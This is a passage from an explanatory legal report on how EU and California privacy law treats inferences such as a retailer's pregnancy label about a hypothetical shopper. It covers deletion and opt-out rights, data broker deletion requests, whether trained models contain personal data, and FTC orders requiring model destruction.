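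The EDPS and the EDPB opposed the amendment in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two bodies argued that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, and that the negative wording would make the law less certain. They also objected to a plan to let the Commission decide when coded data stop being personal, because that would determine the law's scope. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

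On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data. But the Council wants new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

A note from the Council of the EU's negotiations describes a new Article 29a, which would move parts of the GDPR's explanatory text on identification into the binding rules. The article would also instruct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people. Negotiators later added a paragraph about passing on pseudonymised data (Council of the EU, 2026). *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026)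 describes a draft of 3 September under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. This rule would bring back part of the Commission's idea in a different article.

Keeping the definition also does not stop companies from training models on personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) explains that the Council would let companies train AI on it without pseudonymisation if they have a "legitimate interest", subject to people's right to object. Maya's label could therefore remain personal data and still become easier for the insurer to use legally.

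The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores politicians on privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to take a position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can negotiate a final text. Until a new law takes effect, the present definition and the SRB judgment apply.

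### California names inferences in the statute

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) names inferences in its definition of personal information. The definition covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that a business could reasonably link to one. In 2022, its list of examples included inferences "drawn from any of the information identified in this subdivision", if the business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile must reflect such things as the person's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes or abilities.

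Under the California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), people can see the inferences that a business has itself made about them, unless the business shows that an exception applies. Such opinions do not bind the courts, though courts usually give them weight. The opinion sets two conditions for treating an inference as personal information.

The business must have drawn the inference from information on the statute's list, which includes names, purchase histories, online activity, location and other inferences. An inference drawn from another inference therefore qualifies, including the insurer's score, which rests partly on the retailer's label. It makes no difference whether the business collected the underlying facts from the person, bought them from a broker or found them in public records.

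The business must also use the inference to create a profile, which the opinion explains as predicting a salient characteristic of the consumer. The opinion gives the example of a shop that combines a customer's address with online postal information to work out a nine-digit postal code for a delivery. If the shop then deletes the code and does not use it to identify or predict anything about the customer, it does not have to disclose the code as an inference. Maya's retailer does not qualify for this exemption, because the label was meant to predict something about her.

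The person who asked the question suggested that a business does not "collect" an inference it generates itself. The Attorney General replied that the statute gives people a right to information collected about them, which is broader than information collected from them. The distinction also matters for deletion, where the CCPA refers to information that a business collected from the consumer.

The opinion also covers two other defences that a business might raise:

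- **The facts were public.** The CCPA excludes certain public records from personal information, so a business need not hand over a property record on request. If it uses the property record to infer that the owner is about to retire, it must disclose the inference.
- **The inference is a trade secret.** The CCPA does not require a business to reveal trade secrets. But the algorithm that produces an inference can be secret while its result for one person is not, and a business has to disclose only the result. Nobody had given the Attorney General a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. A business that relies on this exception has to explain why it applies and carries the burden of proving it.

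The state's privacy regulator later applied the point about public records to Background Alert, a Californian data broker that searched billions of public records to build and sell profiles. The company also drew inferences from those records about who might be associated with the person a customer had looked up. It had not registered or paid the annual fee, as California requires of data brokers. If it had sold only public records, it could have argued that it sold no personal information and so was not a broker, but the regulator treated the inferences as personal information.

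In a settlement announced in February 2025, Background Alert agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine. No court tested the regulator's interpretation, but the case shows that a Californian company can fall under the data broker rules because of the inferences it makes, even when it makes them entirely from public facts.

### A false label

Even if Maya was shopping for her sister, her label is personal data in the EU, because information does not have to be true to qualify. It is also personal information in California. In an opinion, the state's Attorney General uses pregnancy as an example and notes that wrong or outdated inferences about sensitive subjects can be especially painful for the people they describe.

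Correcting the label is harder than classifying it. If 87 of every 100 customers who score 0.87 turn out to be expecting, the retailer could say that Maya's score is an accurate probability and needs no correction. But the label "expecting a baby" is a false statement about Maya.

In *Nowak*, the Court held that an exam candidate's answers were personal data, even though the candidate cannot use the right of correction to change a wrong answer after the exam, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. Similarly, the retailer's argument about accuracy might limit what Maya can have changed, but it gives no reason to put the score outside the law.

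The sister's case is different because the retailer does not know she exists, though the receipts may reveal something true about her. Unless the retailer can identify her, the label is not her personal data when the retailer holds it.

### A segment of 500 households

A "segment" can be a statistic or a list, and the law treats the two differently. Suppose the retailer calculates that 12% of the 500 households in one district are expecting a baby. If it stores only the district, the number of households and the percentage, nobody can learn from that row whether Maya is expecting, so the row on its own is unlikely to be personal data in the EU. California's definition of personal information likewise excludes aggregate information about a group if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular consumer or household.

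A list of 500 addresses headed "likely expecting" is information about each address rather than a statistic. The CCPA expressly covers households. The GDPR has no such category, but the holder of the list can usually identify the people who live at an address, especially with a customer file as well.

The statistic can also become personal data later because of its purpose. If the retailer copies "12%" into Maya's profile and uses it to decide whether to send her an advertisement, it is using the figure to evaluate her, even though the number came from her neighbours. A company cannot avoid this result by saying that the figure describes the district, because it has chosen to apply the figure to her.

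### An embedding

The retailer's 64 numbers summarising Maya's purchases count as "any information" even though they mean nothing to a human reader. If the retailer stores them beside her loyalty number and uses them to predict what she will buy, she is identifiable and the numbers relate to her by their purpose, so they are personal data under the argument from the definition.

Removing the loyalty number raises the same issue as the coded comments in the SRB case. Someone who has Maya's receipts and the model that makes the embeddings could recompute her 64 numbers and look for the matching row, so the row is personal data for that holder. A company with neither the receipts nor the model, and no other way to identify her, could argue that the row is not personal data in its hands.

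An amendment to California's law, in effect since 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. An embedding fits that description well. For it to be personal information, the company would still have to be able to link it to Maya, and if the embedding counts only as an inference, the company must also have made it to build a profile. An embedding that a retailer produces to predict customers' tastes would very probably meet the second condition. Neither the SRB judgment nor the Attorney General's opinion discussed embeddings, so this conclusion applies their tests to a case they did not decide.

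### A score that nobody has used

Suppose the insurer's computer scores every customer overnight and saves the results. The stranger who shares Maya's postcode gets a score of 0.74, but the insurer cancels its campaign and no employee ever looks at it.

In the EU, a score that an insurer infers about an identifiable customer is personal data as soon as the insurer saves it. The score is information about her, so it counts even if it has no effect on her, and the GDPR treats storage itself as a use of data. She can ask for the score even if the insurer has only stored it.

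California's profile condition leaves slightly more room for argument. The opinion refers to inferences that a business uses to create a profile, and the insurer could say that it used this one for nothing. But the statute refers to the reason for drawing an inference, and the insurer drew this one only to predict whether the customer was about to have a child. The Attorney General also wrote that an inference about someone's propensities becomes part of their profile when the business makes it. The shop did not have to disclose the delivery postal code because it had not inferred the code to predict anything about the customer and did not keep it. The insurer did make a prediction about the customer, and it has kept the score.

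## Which inferences a deletion or opt-out request reaches

Maya's label is very probably personal data in both the EU and California, but she may still be unable to have it erased. Each privacy right is worded differently, and some cover only part of what counts as personal data. Californians, for example, can usually see the inferences a business has made about them and stop it from selling those inferences, but they may be unable to make it delete them.

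### "About" and "from" in California

The CCPA describes the information it covers differently from one right to the next.

| Right | Information covered | Does it reach the retailer's label? |
|---|---|---|
| To know what a business holds | Collected about the person | Yes |
| To stop its sale | Any personal information about the person | Yes, for future sales |
| To correct it | Inaccurate information the business maintains about the person | Yes, if the label is inaccurate |
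| To delete it | Collected from the person | Doubtful |

The Attorney General reads "about" as covering more than "from", which lets Maya see the label but weakens her request to delete it. The retailer collected the receipts from her at the till, but its own model produced the label. On the plain wording, the retailer can delete the receipts and keep the label.

Maya could answer that the CCPA's definition of collecting includes observing a person's behavior, and that the label summarizes the shopping the retailer observed. This argument works better for a record of her clicks than for a guess that she was pregnant, because the retailer never observed her pregnancy.

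The insurer's copy is an easier case because the insurer bought the label from the retailer rather than collecting it from Maya. An ordinary deletion request would reach only what she had told the insurer herself. The retailer's duty to pass deletion requests on to buyers doesn't help her much either, because if the label falls outside the right to delete, the retailer has no deletion of it to pass on.

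Opting out of sale covers the label, but Maya's request in July came too late to stop the sale in May.

### How the Delete Act platform works

A right limited to information collected from the person would cover almost nothing held by a data broker, which by definition has no direct relationship with the people in its files. California's Delete Act of 2023 addresses this with DROP, a state platform that sends one request to every registered broker. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, set out the procedure in *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a regulation in force since 1 January 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

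1. Maya proves that she lives in California and enters identifiers such as her name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID or her car's identification number.
2. The platform turns the identifiers into hashes. A hash is a scrambled code that the same input always produces and that is hard to turn back into the original.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists that match the kinds of identifier it holds.
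4. The broker puts its own records into a standard form, so that 12 January 1990 becomes 19900112, and hashes them with the same algorithm.
5. Where two hashes match, the broker deletes the personal information linked to that identifier, including inferences. It also tells its service providers and contractors to delete what they hold.
6. The next time it connects, the broker reports one of four results for each request: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found.

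Up to 45 days can pass before a broker downloads Maya's request, and up to 45 more before it reports back, so she may wait 90 days for an answer.

Some lists combine several identifiers. For a list built from name, date of birth and ZIP code, the broker computes

*H*( *H*(first name) + *H*(last name) + *H*(date of birth) + *H*(ZIP code) )

where *H* is the hashing algorithm and + means joining the codes end to end. Changing any one item changes the result completely. If a broker has only Maya's old ZIP code, this list will not find her, although her email address or phone number still might. For this reason, CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) encourages people to enter more identifiers.

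Sometimes one identifier matches several people, as when a family shares a phone number. The broker then cannot tell whose request it is, so it stops selling the data of everyone who matches and deletes nothing. The inferences about Maya would stay in its files.

### Which inferences a broker must erase

The regulation requires a broker to delete inferences based "in whole or in part" on information that it collected from third parties, or from the person outside a first-party interaction. A first-party interaction is one in which the person deliberately deals with the business, for example by shopping there. Suppose that the retailer had also sold its list to a broker. The broker's file on Maya might contain these items:

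| Item in the broker's file | Where it came from | Must the broker delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Expecting a baby" | Bought from the retailer | Yes |
| "Likely to want a larger car" | Inferred from the bought label and Maya's answers in the broker's own app | Yes, because part of the basis came from a third party |
| "Interested in cooking" | Inferred only from her use of the broker's own app | No |
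| "Owns a flat" | Copied from a public property record | No |
| "About to move house" | Inferred from public property records | Probably, because the regulator treated such inferences as personal information in the Background Alert case |

The words "in part" matter because brokers build scores from many fields. Without those words, a broker could keep almost any inference by adding to its inputs one fact the person had given it directly.

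They would also matter to the retailer if it sold enough outside data to count as a broker. It made Maya's label entirely from its own receipts, so the first-party exception would let it keep the label. If its model had also used a purchased "recently moved" field, the label would be based partly on third-party data and the retailer would have to delete it. A shopper with the same label at two shops could therefore succeed in removing it from only one.

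A business can claim the exception only if it has a direct relationship with the person, which requires that the person intended to deal with the business to learn about, buy or use its products. Getting data straight from someone's phone is not enough, and neither is receiving a privacy request from them.

The regulation also counts Maya's kind of data, information about buying prenatal vitamins and inferences drawn from it, as reproductive health care data. Brokers must disclose in the public registry whether they collect such data. A broker that gets this wrong owes $200 for each day the error remains, even if it was an honest mistake, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

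### Backups and the record that remains

A broker can wait to delete data in archives and backups until it restores them to an active system or opens them for a sale, a disclosure or another commercial purpose. An archived training table could therefore hold Maya's label for years. If the broker opened the table to retrain a model it sells, it would very probably be using the archive commercially and would have to delete her data first.

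Unless Maya cancels her request, the broker must also permanently keep the minimum data it needs to recognise her, and may use that data for almost nothing else. Brokers buy new records all the time. If a broker erased every trace of her, it would not recognise her in the next delivery and would start a new file. Brokers that found no match must keep the hashed lists too, and check new records against them before selling anything.

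Older opt-outs often lacked this protection. Justin Sherman of EPIC says some brokers tell people that their data will probably return within weeks. The people-search site Spokeo states that data may reappear "without notice" as new public records arrive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales*.

### What "delete" permits for training data

Under the regulation, a broker can delete personal information by permanently erasing it, deidentifying it, or aggregating it with other people's. California law treats data as deidentified if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular person and the business publicly commits not to try.

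The three methods have much the same result for an advertising list, because an advertiser cannot reach Maya with a list that has no names or contact details, but they differ a great deal for training data. Only a row's label and features affect the weights of a logistic regression, so removing the person's name does not change the row's effect on the model.

Aggregation can also preserve the effect of deleted rows. Suppose a logistic regression uses only yes-or-no features and bands, such as age 30 to 34. A broker can fit the same model without the individual rows, using a table that counts the people with each combination of features and how many of them have the label. The broker could replace 200,000 rows with this table, report every matching request as "deleted", and still train the model.

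The clause has limits. A row with Maya's full purchase history might identify her even without her name, and a combination of features that only one person has is not really an aggregate. Brokers could avoid both limits by using fewer and broader features, but this would often make the model less accurate.

The clause is reasonable in that privacy law protects identifiable people, and a count of 212 expectant parents among 1,400 customers reveals little about any of them. The objection is that Maya asked the broker to stop profiting from a guess about her, and the guess still helps train a product that scores other people. The product can score her too, if a client runs it on a customer file that includes her. The clause covers the data, and whether a company must change a model it has already trained is a separate question.

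### Use and enforcement since August 2026

More than 550,000 Californians had signed up for the platform by the start of October, and over 650 brokers were registered. According to CalPrivacy, 99% of these people had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by 100 or more.

These figures suggest that matching works, but they come from the brokers' own reports, and "deleted" can mean deidentified. They also don't show separately what happened to inferences. A person sees one status for each broker, so someone whose address was erased but whose predicted income was overlooked would still see "deleted".

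The platform has changed who receives requests. Before it opened, most brokers received few, but some received many. The location data company Cuebiq processed 26 million deletion requests in 2024, partly because other companies passed opt-outs on to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

A broker that misses its deadline can owe $200 per request per day, according to HeySoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could therefore cost a broker $6 million.

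The first cases since August concern earlier steps in the process. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes how an Iowa broker settled claims that it had not registered and had demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. On 27 August the regulator, CalPrivacy, adopted an order against SalesIntel, a Virginia company that sells more than 200 million professional contacts along with inferences about people's career changes. That case, recorded in *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026), was brought under the duty to register. In what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a fine of $36,400 and a promise to honour requests made through the platform.

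Neither case tested whether a broker had erased its inferences, which is hard to check from outside. Outside audits should make it easier. From 2028, brokers must have one every three years, according to Stanford (2026).

### Erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR's right to erasure, in Article 17, covers personal data "concerning" a person, not only data collected from them, so it can reach a label that a company made or bought. The right to data portability is narrower and lets people take with them only the data they have "provided".

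Instead, a person needs one of six grounds, which the EU's regulators list in EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Four of them could apply to Maya's label:

- **The company no longer needs the data.** "Expecting a baby" goes out of date within months, so the retailer would struggle to explain why it still needs the label a year later.
- **She withdraws her consent**, and the company has no other legal ground for using the data.
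- **She objects** to direct marketing, or objects successfully to another use.
- **The company used the data unlawfully.** The label is very probably health data, which a retailer can generally use for advertising only with explicit consent. If Maya never gave it, she can demand erasure without withdrawing anything.

The other two grounds cover data that a law requires the company to erase, and data collected from children through online services.

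The company can still refuse under one of five exceptions, which include legal claims and statistical or research purposes. The statistical exception applies only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, so an insurer could not use it to keep one person's row in a training table of 200,000. Insurers also cannot assume that they may keep everything for legal reasons. The Maltese regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy.

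### Objecting and withdrawing consent

The strength of an objection depends on what the company is doing. If Maya objects to direct marketing, the retailer must stop using the label to choose her advertisements, and it cannot argue that its interests outweigh hers. If the retailer uses the label to forecast demand for nappies at her local branch, she must give reasons related to her own situation, and the retailer can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override them.

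Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not affect whether a company's earlier use of the data was lawful. If Maya had validly agreed to the label and its sale and then withdrawn consent in July, the labelling, the sale and the insurer's training run would all remain lawful.

The rule that withdrawing consent is not retroactive protects companies from liability for conduct that was permitted at the time. For inferences, the rule greatly weakens withdrawal, because the steps with the longest-lasting effects, such as a sale or a training run, happen once and early.

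However, the rule does not let the retailer keep the label. From July the retailer needs another legal ground even to store it, and for health data it is unlikely to have one. Without one, it must erase the label, even though it made the label lawfully. The rule also covers only processing based on valid consent. If the loyalty form mentioned "offers" but not pregnancy, Maya had probably never agreed to the label, and neither making nor selling it was lawful.

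### Telling the companies that received the label

Under Article 19, a company that erases or corrects data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. Maya could therefore learn about the insurer, whereas Californians often cannot find out who received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person who asks for access is normally entitled to know who the recipients are, not just a description such as "insurers".

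The notice does not itself erase the insurer's copy. The insurer has to decide whether it still has a legal ground to keep the label. If the insurer does nothing, Maya has to send it her own request.

The *Proximus* judgment of 2022 goes further where several companies rely on the same consent. A Belgian phone subscriber asked Proximus, which published telephone directories, to remove his details. Proximus did so, but listed him again after a routine update from his phone company. The Court held that he needed to withdraw his consent with only one of the companies. Proximus had to tell the others, including the phone company that had supplied the data. If Maya's consent covered both the retailer and the insurer, one message in July would be enough for both.

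### Why a guess is harder to correct than a fact

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. If the retailer has Maya's date of birth wrong, she can show her passport and the retailer can correct it. Her label is harder to correct.

A woman wrongly inferred to be pregnant may have to reveal more about her health, or that her sister is pregnant, to correct the inference. Many other inferences have no correct answer to replace them with. For example, nobody can prove today that a person is not "likely to switch insurer next year".

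A correction may also be temporary. If the retailer changes the label to "not expecting" but keeps the receipts and the model, the next overnight run will produce 0.87 again and restore the old label. To make the correction last, the retailer must store Maya's answer separately and give it priority over the model.

The GDPR gives Maya partial remedies. She can ask the retailer to restrict its use of the label while it checks her claim, and she can have a statement such as "bought for a relative" added to incomplete data. Acxiom treats a correction request as a deletion request, which avoids the argument about the right answer, but a model could make the same guess again.

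### Other laws that name inferences

Several American states have written inferences into their laws more directly than California did in its ordinary right to delete.

| Law | What it covers | Effect on Maya's label |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act | The right to delete expressly includes data from other sources and "derived data" | She can ask both the retailer and the insurer to delete it |
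| Colorado's privacy rules | "Sensitive data inferences", which indicate such things as health, religion or sexual orientation | The retailer generally needs her consent before making it |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Health data that a company infers from non-health information, including by machine learning | She can have it deleted, and the companies that received it must delete it too |

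Colorado's rules apply earliest, when a company makes the inference. A company can make a sensitive inference about an adult without consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the company uses the inference for nothing else, shares it with nobody and deletes it within 24 hours. Maya's retailer would fail this test as soon as it stored the label for an advertising campaign.

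In guidance that uses an example almost identical to Maya's situation, Washington's Attorney General explains that ordinary shopping records are not necessarily health data, but a "pregnancy prediction score" that a retailer works out from them is. The Act also requires companies to delete data from backups within six months and lets people sue. It protects someone like Maya only partly, because it would not cover an inference that she is "likely to buy a larger car."

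### How often companies comply

In 2025, 32 regulators across Europe jointly reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered, more than half of them public bodies. Regulators in Estonia and Greece chose retailers with loyalty schemes like the one Maya joined. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average". Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, according to the EDPB.

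None of the seven recurring problems in the review concerns inferences as such, but several would affect them:

- **Finding the data.** Seventeen regulators reported missing or incomplete procedures. Some organisations had trouble working out which data a request covered, and one assumed that emails never counted. An organisation like that could easily miss a label in a feature table.
- **Backups.** Half of the regulators raised concerns. Many organisations simply waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Some replaced the person's details with random characters.
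- **Anonymising instead of deleting.** This was common, and some organisations only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements.

Answering was often voluntary, so organisations with poor procedures may have been less likely to reply. Procedures overall could therefore be worse than the review suggests.

The American evidence mostly concerns requests to see data. In the project that produced the Acxiom files, Consumer Reports found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests to see personal data. Its volunteers had received more than 100 files by mid-September 2026, The Markup reported. The volunteers were not a random sample, and the study did not measure deletion. Still, people who cannot see their file cannot check whether a broker erased the inferences in it.

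In an earlier experiment that did not rely on volunteers, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent an access request in 2025 to each of the 543 data brokers then registered in California, and more than 40% never replied. That share is higher than the Consumer Reports figure, even though it excludes brokers that sent inadequate answers.

A study reported by Bloomberg Law found that about a dozen businesses, including Meta and Uber, made people log in to an account or pay for a subscription before they could opt out of data sharing or sales. Someone whose data a company bought from a broker may have no account with that company.

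## Whether a trained model must be changed or destroyed

Even if the insurer grants Maya's deletion request, clears the label from her profile and removes her row from its saved training table, the model's weights stay the same. The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data, so her request extends to the model only if the model itself contains personal data about her. European regulators disagree about when a model does. Regulators can also order a company to change or destroy a model, without a request from Maya, because the company broke the law in building it. The best-known such orders are American.

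### Hamburg's view of language models

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues from the way a large language model handles text that the model stores no personal data.

Software first splits the text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and so on. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reflect which tokens tend to follow others. After "Mü", for example, "ller" is more likely in some contexts than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner concludes that the weights record patterns of language, not facts about a woman named Mia Müller.

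The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The commissioner's view is that "ller" points to neither a particular person nor anything belonging to one.

Researchers have nevertheless made language models reproduce passages of their training data, including personal details. The commissioner doubts this proves that the models store personal data in the legal sense. A model can produce a correct detail by coincidence, so an attacker needs the original training data to check, and developers seldom publish it. The attacks also take skill, time and money, and German law may forbid some of them. The Court counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort.

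On this view, people can demand access to or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model behind it. A company also does not break the law merely by using a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

The paper covers only language models. If the same reasoning applied to the insurer's model, Maya could have her own score erased but could not have the weights changed or deleted. The Danish regulator had already taken a similar position on AI models generally in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

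Other German regulators disagree. The federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation by stating that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The regulator in Baden-Württemberg thinks that numbers encoding data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

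### The European Data Protection Board's test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), requested by the Irish regulator, rejects any single answer for all models. It starts from the point that information can relate to a person even when a company has encoded it in a form only machines can read, so a model's weights can hold personal data.

Some models plainly do, because their makers designed them to give out information about the people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a voice model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely, for every person in the training data:

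- someone extracts that person's data from the model directly, for instance by studying the weights;
- someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The company has to consider all the means that it or others, including people never meant to have access, are reasonably likely to use. A model open to the public therefore needs tougher testing than one that a few employees use. The company also has to document its tests. If a regulator cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to show compliance.

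The insurer's logistic regression could reveal a person's label even though its weights combine the records of 200,000 people. Suppose Maya were the insurer's only customer in her postcode. The software adjusts each weight by η(*y* − *p*)*x*, and *x* for that postcode would be 1 only in her row, so only her row would change that weight. Because *p* is always between 0 and 1, her label of 1 would raise the weight with every adjustment, while a label of 0 would have lowered it. If the weight started at zero, anyone who could see it and knew that she was the only customer there could tell her label from whether the weight was positive or negative.

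*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, lists rare records as a warning sign. It gives the example of a neural network that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the network might be noticeably more confident about those homes, and an attacker could work out which households had taken part. Other warning signs are duplicated records, many weights for the amount of data, and training without mathematical privacy guarantees. The insurer could merge small postcodes into larger areas so that no weight depended on one customer.

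The second half of the EDPB's test is harder to apply to a model that scores people. The insurer can enter Maya's details and get a high score, which is personal data about someone in the training set. But the model would give the same score to the stranger who shares her details and contributed no label, so the better reading seems to be that the score does not prove the model stores anything about Maya. However, the EDPB wrote that a regulator should look for evidence that outputs do not relate to the people in the training data. A strict regulator could use that sentence against a company that scores the same customers it trained on.

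California's amended law points towards a similar test, because it refers to AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. A Californian's right to deletion would still cover only information collected "from" her.

### France's guidance on retraining and filters

If the model is not anonymous, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) sets out what a company should do when someone asks for erasure:

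1. The company tells the person whether it is treating the request as one about the training data, the model or both.
2. It looks for the person in the training data, if it still has them, and then tests whether the model has memorised anything about the person. It can ask the person for help, such as a prompt that brings out the information.
3. It removes the person's data from the training set and retrains the model. It can group several requests into one retraining, and can take up to three months if it explains the delay.
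4. It gives the new version to the model's users, if necessary with a contract that obliges them to use only an up-to-date version.
5. If retraining would be disproportionate, it filters the system's outputs instead, and must show that the filter works and that people cannot easily get around it.

The CNIL prefers general filters that remove personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist changes the model's outputs about only those people, so an attacker might use the difference to identify them.

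Whether retraining is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, how much harm disclosure could do, and what retraining would cost. In one example from the CNIL, a public figure asks a company to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes their official role. Retraining would be very expensive, so the company may in principle refuse. In another, a person discovers that a model trained on real claims to help insurers reveals how much they received in a settlement. The company must in principle offer a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

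Maya's case is closer to the claims model, because pregnancy is sensitive information. An ordinary computer can refit a logistic regression on 199,999 rows in minutes, so the insurer could hardly argue that retraining is too expensive. But the CNIL's approach gives people the weakest rights over the largest models, because those cost the most to retrain.

Retraining also requires the training data. The CNIL does not expect a company that cannot identify people in its training data to keep the data just to answer requests. Deleting training data is usually good privacy practice, but an insurer that had deleted its table would have nothing to retrain on and could offer Maya only a filter.

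A filter that blocks Maya's score would leave the model's weights unchanged, and it is unclear whether that counts as erasure. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* explains that the GDPR does not define deletion, and that past decisions have accepted anonymising data or removing it from search results as well as destroying it. According to the post, filtering is imperfect, and machine unlearning is unlikely to satisfy laws that require complete and permanent erasure.

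### When the training itself broke the law

If the insurer had no legal ground for training on the purchased labels, a European regulator could fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased separately, the regulator could order the insurer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the relevant factors listed by the EDPB are the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. A company's willingness to retrain counts in its favour.

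The EDPB also says that the original breach can make later use of the model unlawful, depending on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it.

| Situation | The EDPB's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the company that trained it also uses it | The regulator decides case by case. If the company relies on its legitimate interests, the earlier breach weighs against it. | The insurer scores its own customers |
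| The model contains personal data, and a different company uses it | The new user must make an appropriate check of how the developer built the model, and cannot ignore a breach that a regulator or court has already found | The insurer licenses the model to a bank |
| The company made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not cover the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. It still covers any personal data that users feed in. | The insurer shows that nobody can extract a customer's label |

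The retailer sold the insurer a list rather than a model, so the insurer did the training itself and cannot blame an earlier developer. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) advises anyone who buys data for training to check that the seller states the source, that no authority has banned the data's use, that there is no glaring doubt about their lawfulness, and that they contain no sensitive data. If they do, the buyer should make further checks. A list of customers who are "expecting a baby" calls for further checks, so the insurer should have asked for proof of explicit consent.

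The retailer trained its own model on data about customers with baby registries. If those customers validly agreed to that use of their data, the retailer built the model lawfully, and Maya's complaint concerns only its use on her. If they did not agree, the retailer is in the same position as the insurer.

The EDPB left out the extra rules on sensitive data, so its scenarios may be too lenient for a model trained on pregnancy labels. Under these scenarios, a company can also train a model unlawfully, show that it is anonymous and go on using it. The EDPB partly addresses this problem by keeping regulators' power to act against the original training, which includes ordering the company to erase the model. Some national laws go further. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

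Maya can ask for erasure of unlawfully processed data and complain to her regulator, but the regulator decides what action to take. She has no right to make it order the insurer to destroy the model.

### American model deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required several companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up unlawful gains. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data.

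The best-documented order concerns Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, set three deadlines:

- **30 days** to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
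- **90 days** to delete face embeddings, unless the user had expressly consented to them.
- **90 days** to delete any "Affected Work Product", which means models or algorithms that the company developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

The company could keep an embedding if the user consented, but consent did not allow it to keep a model. The definition of Affected Work Product has no exception for consent and no minimum amount of data, so one user's photos would have been enough to require a model's deletion. The company could keep items that a law, court or government agency required it to keep, but it had to describe them to the FTC and delete them once the obligation ended. It also had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

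Later orders used similar wording for other kinds of data.

| Case | Source data | Derived products to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Personal information about children, collected through a weight-loss app | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Photos and videos of shoppers, used in a pharmacy chain's face recognition system | "Data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from them |
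| X-Mode and InMarket, 2024 | Records of where people's phones had been | Products made from the records, unless the company obtains consent or makes the data deidentified or non-sensitive |
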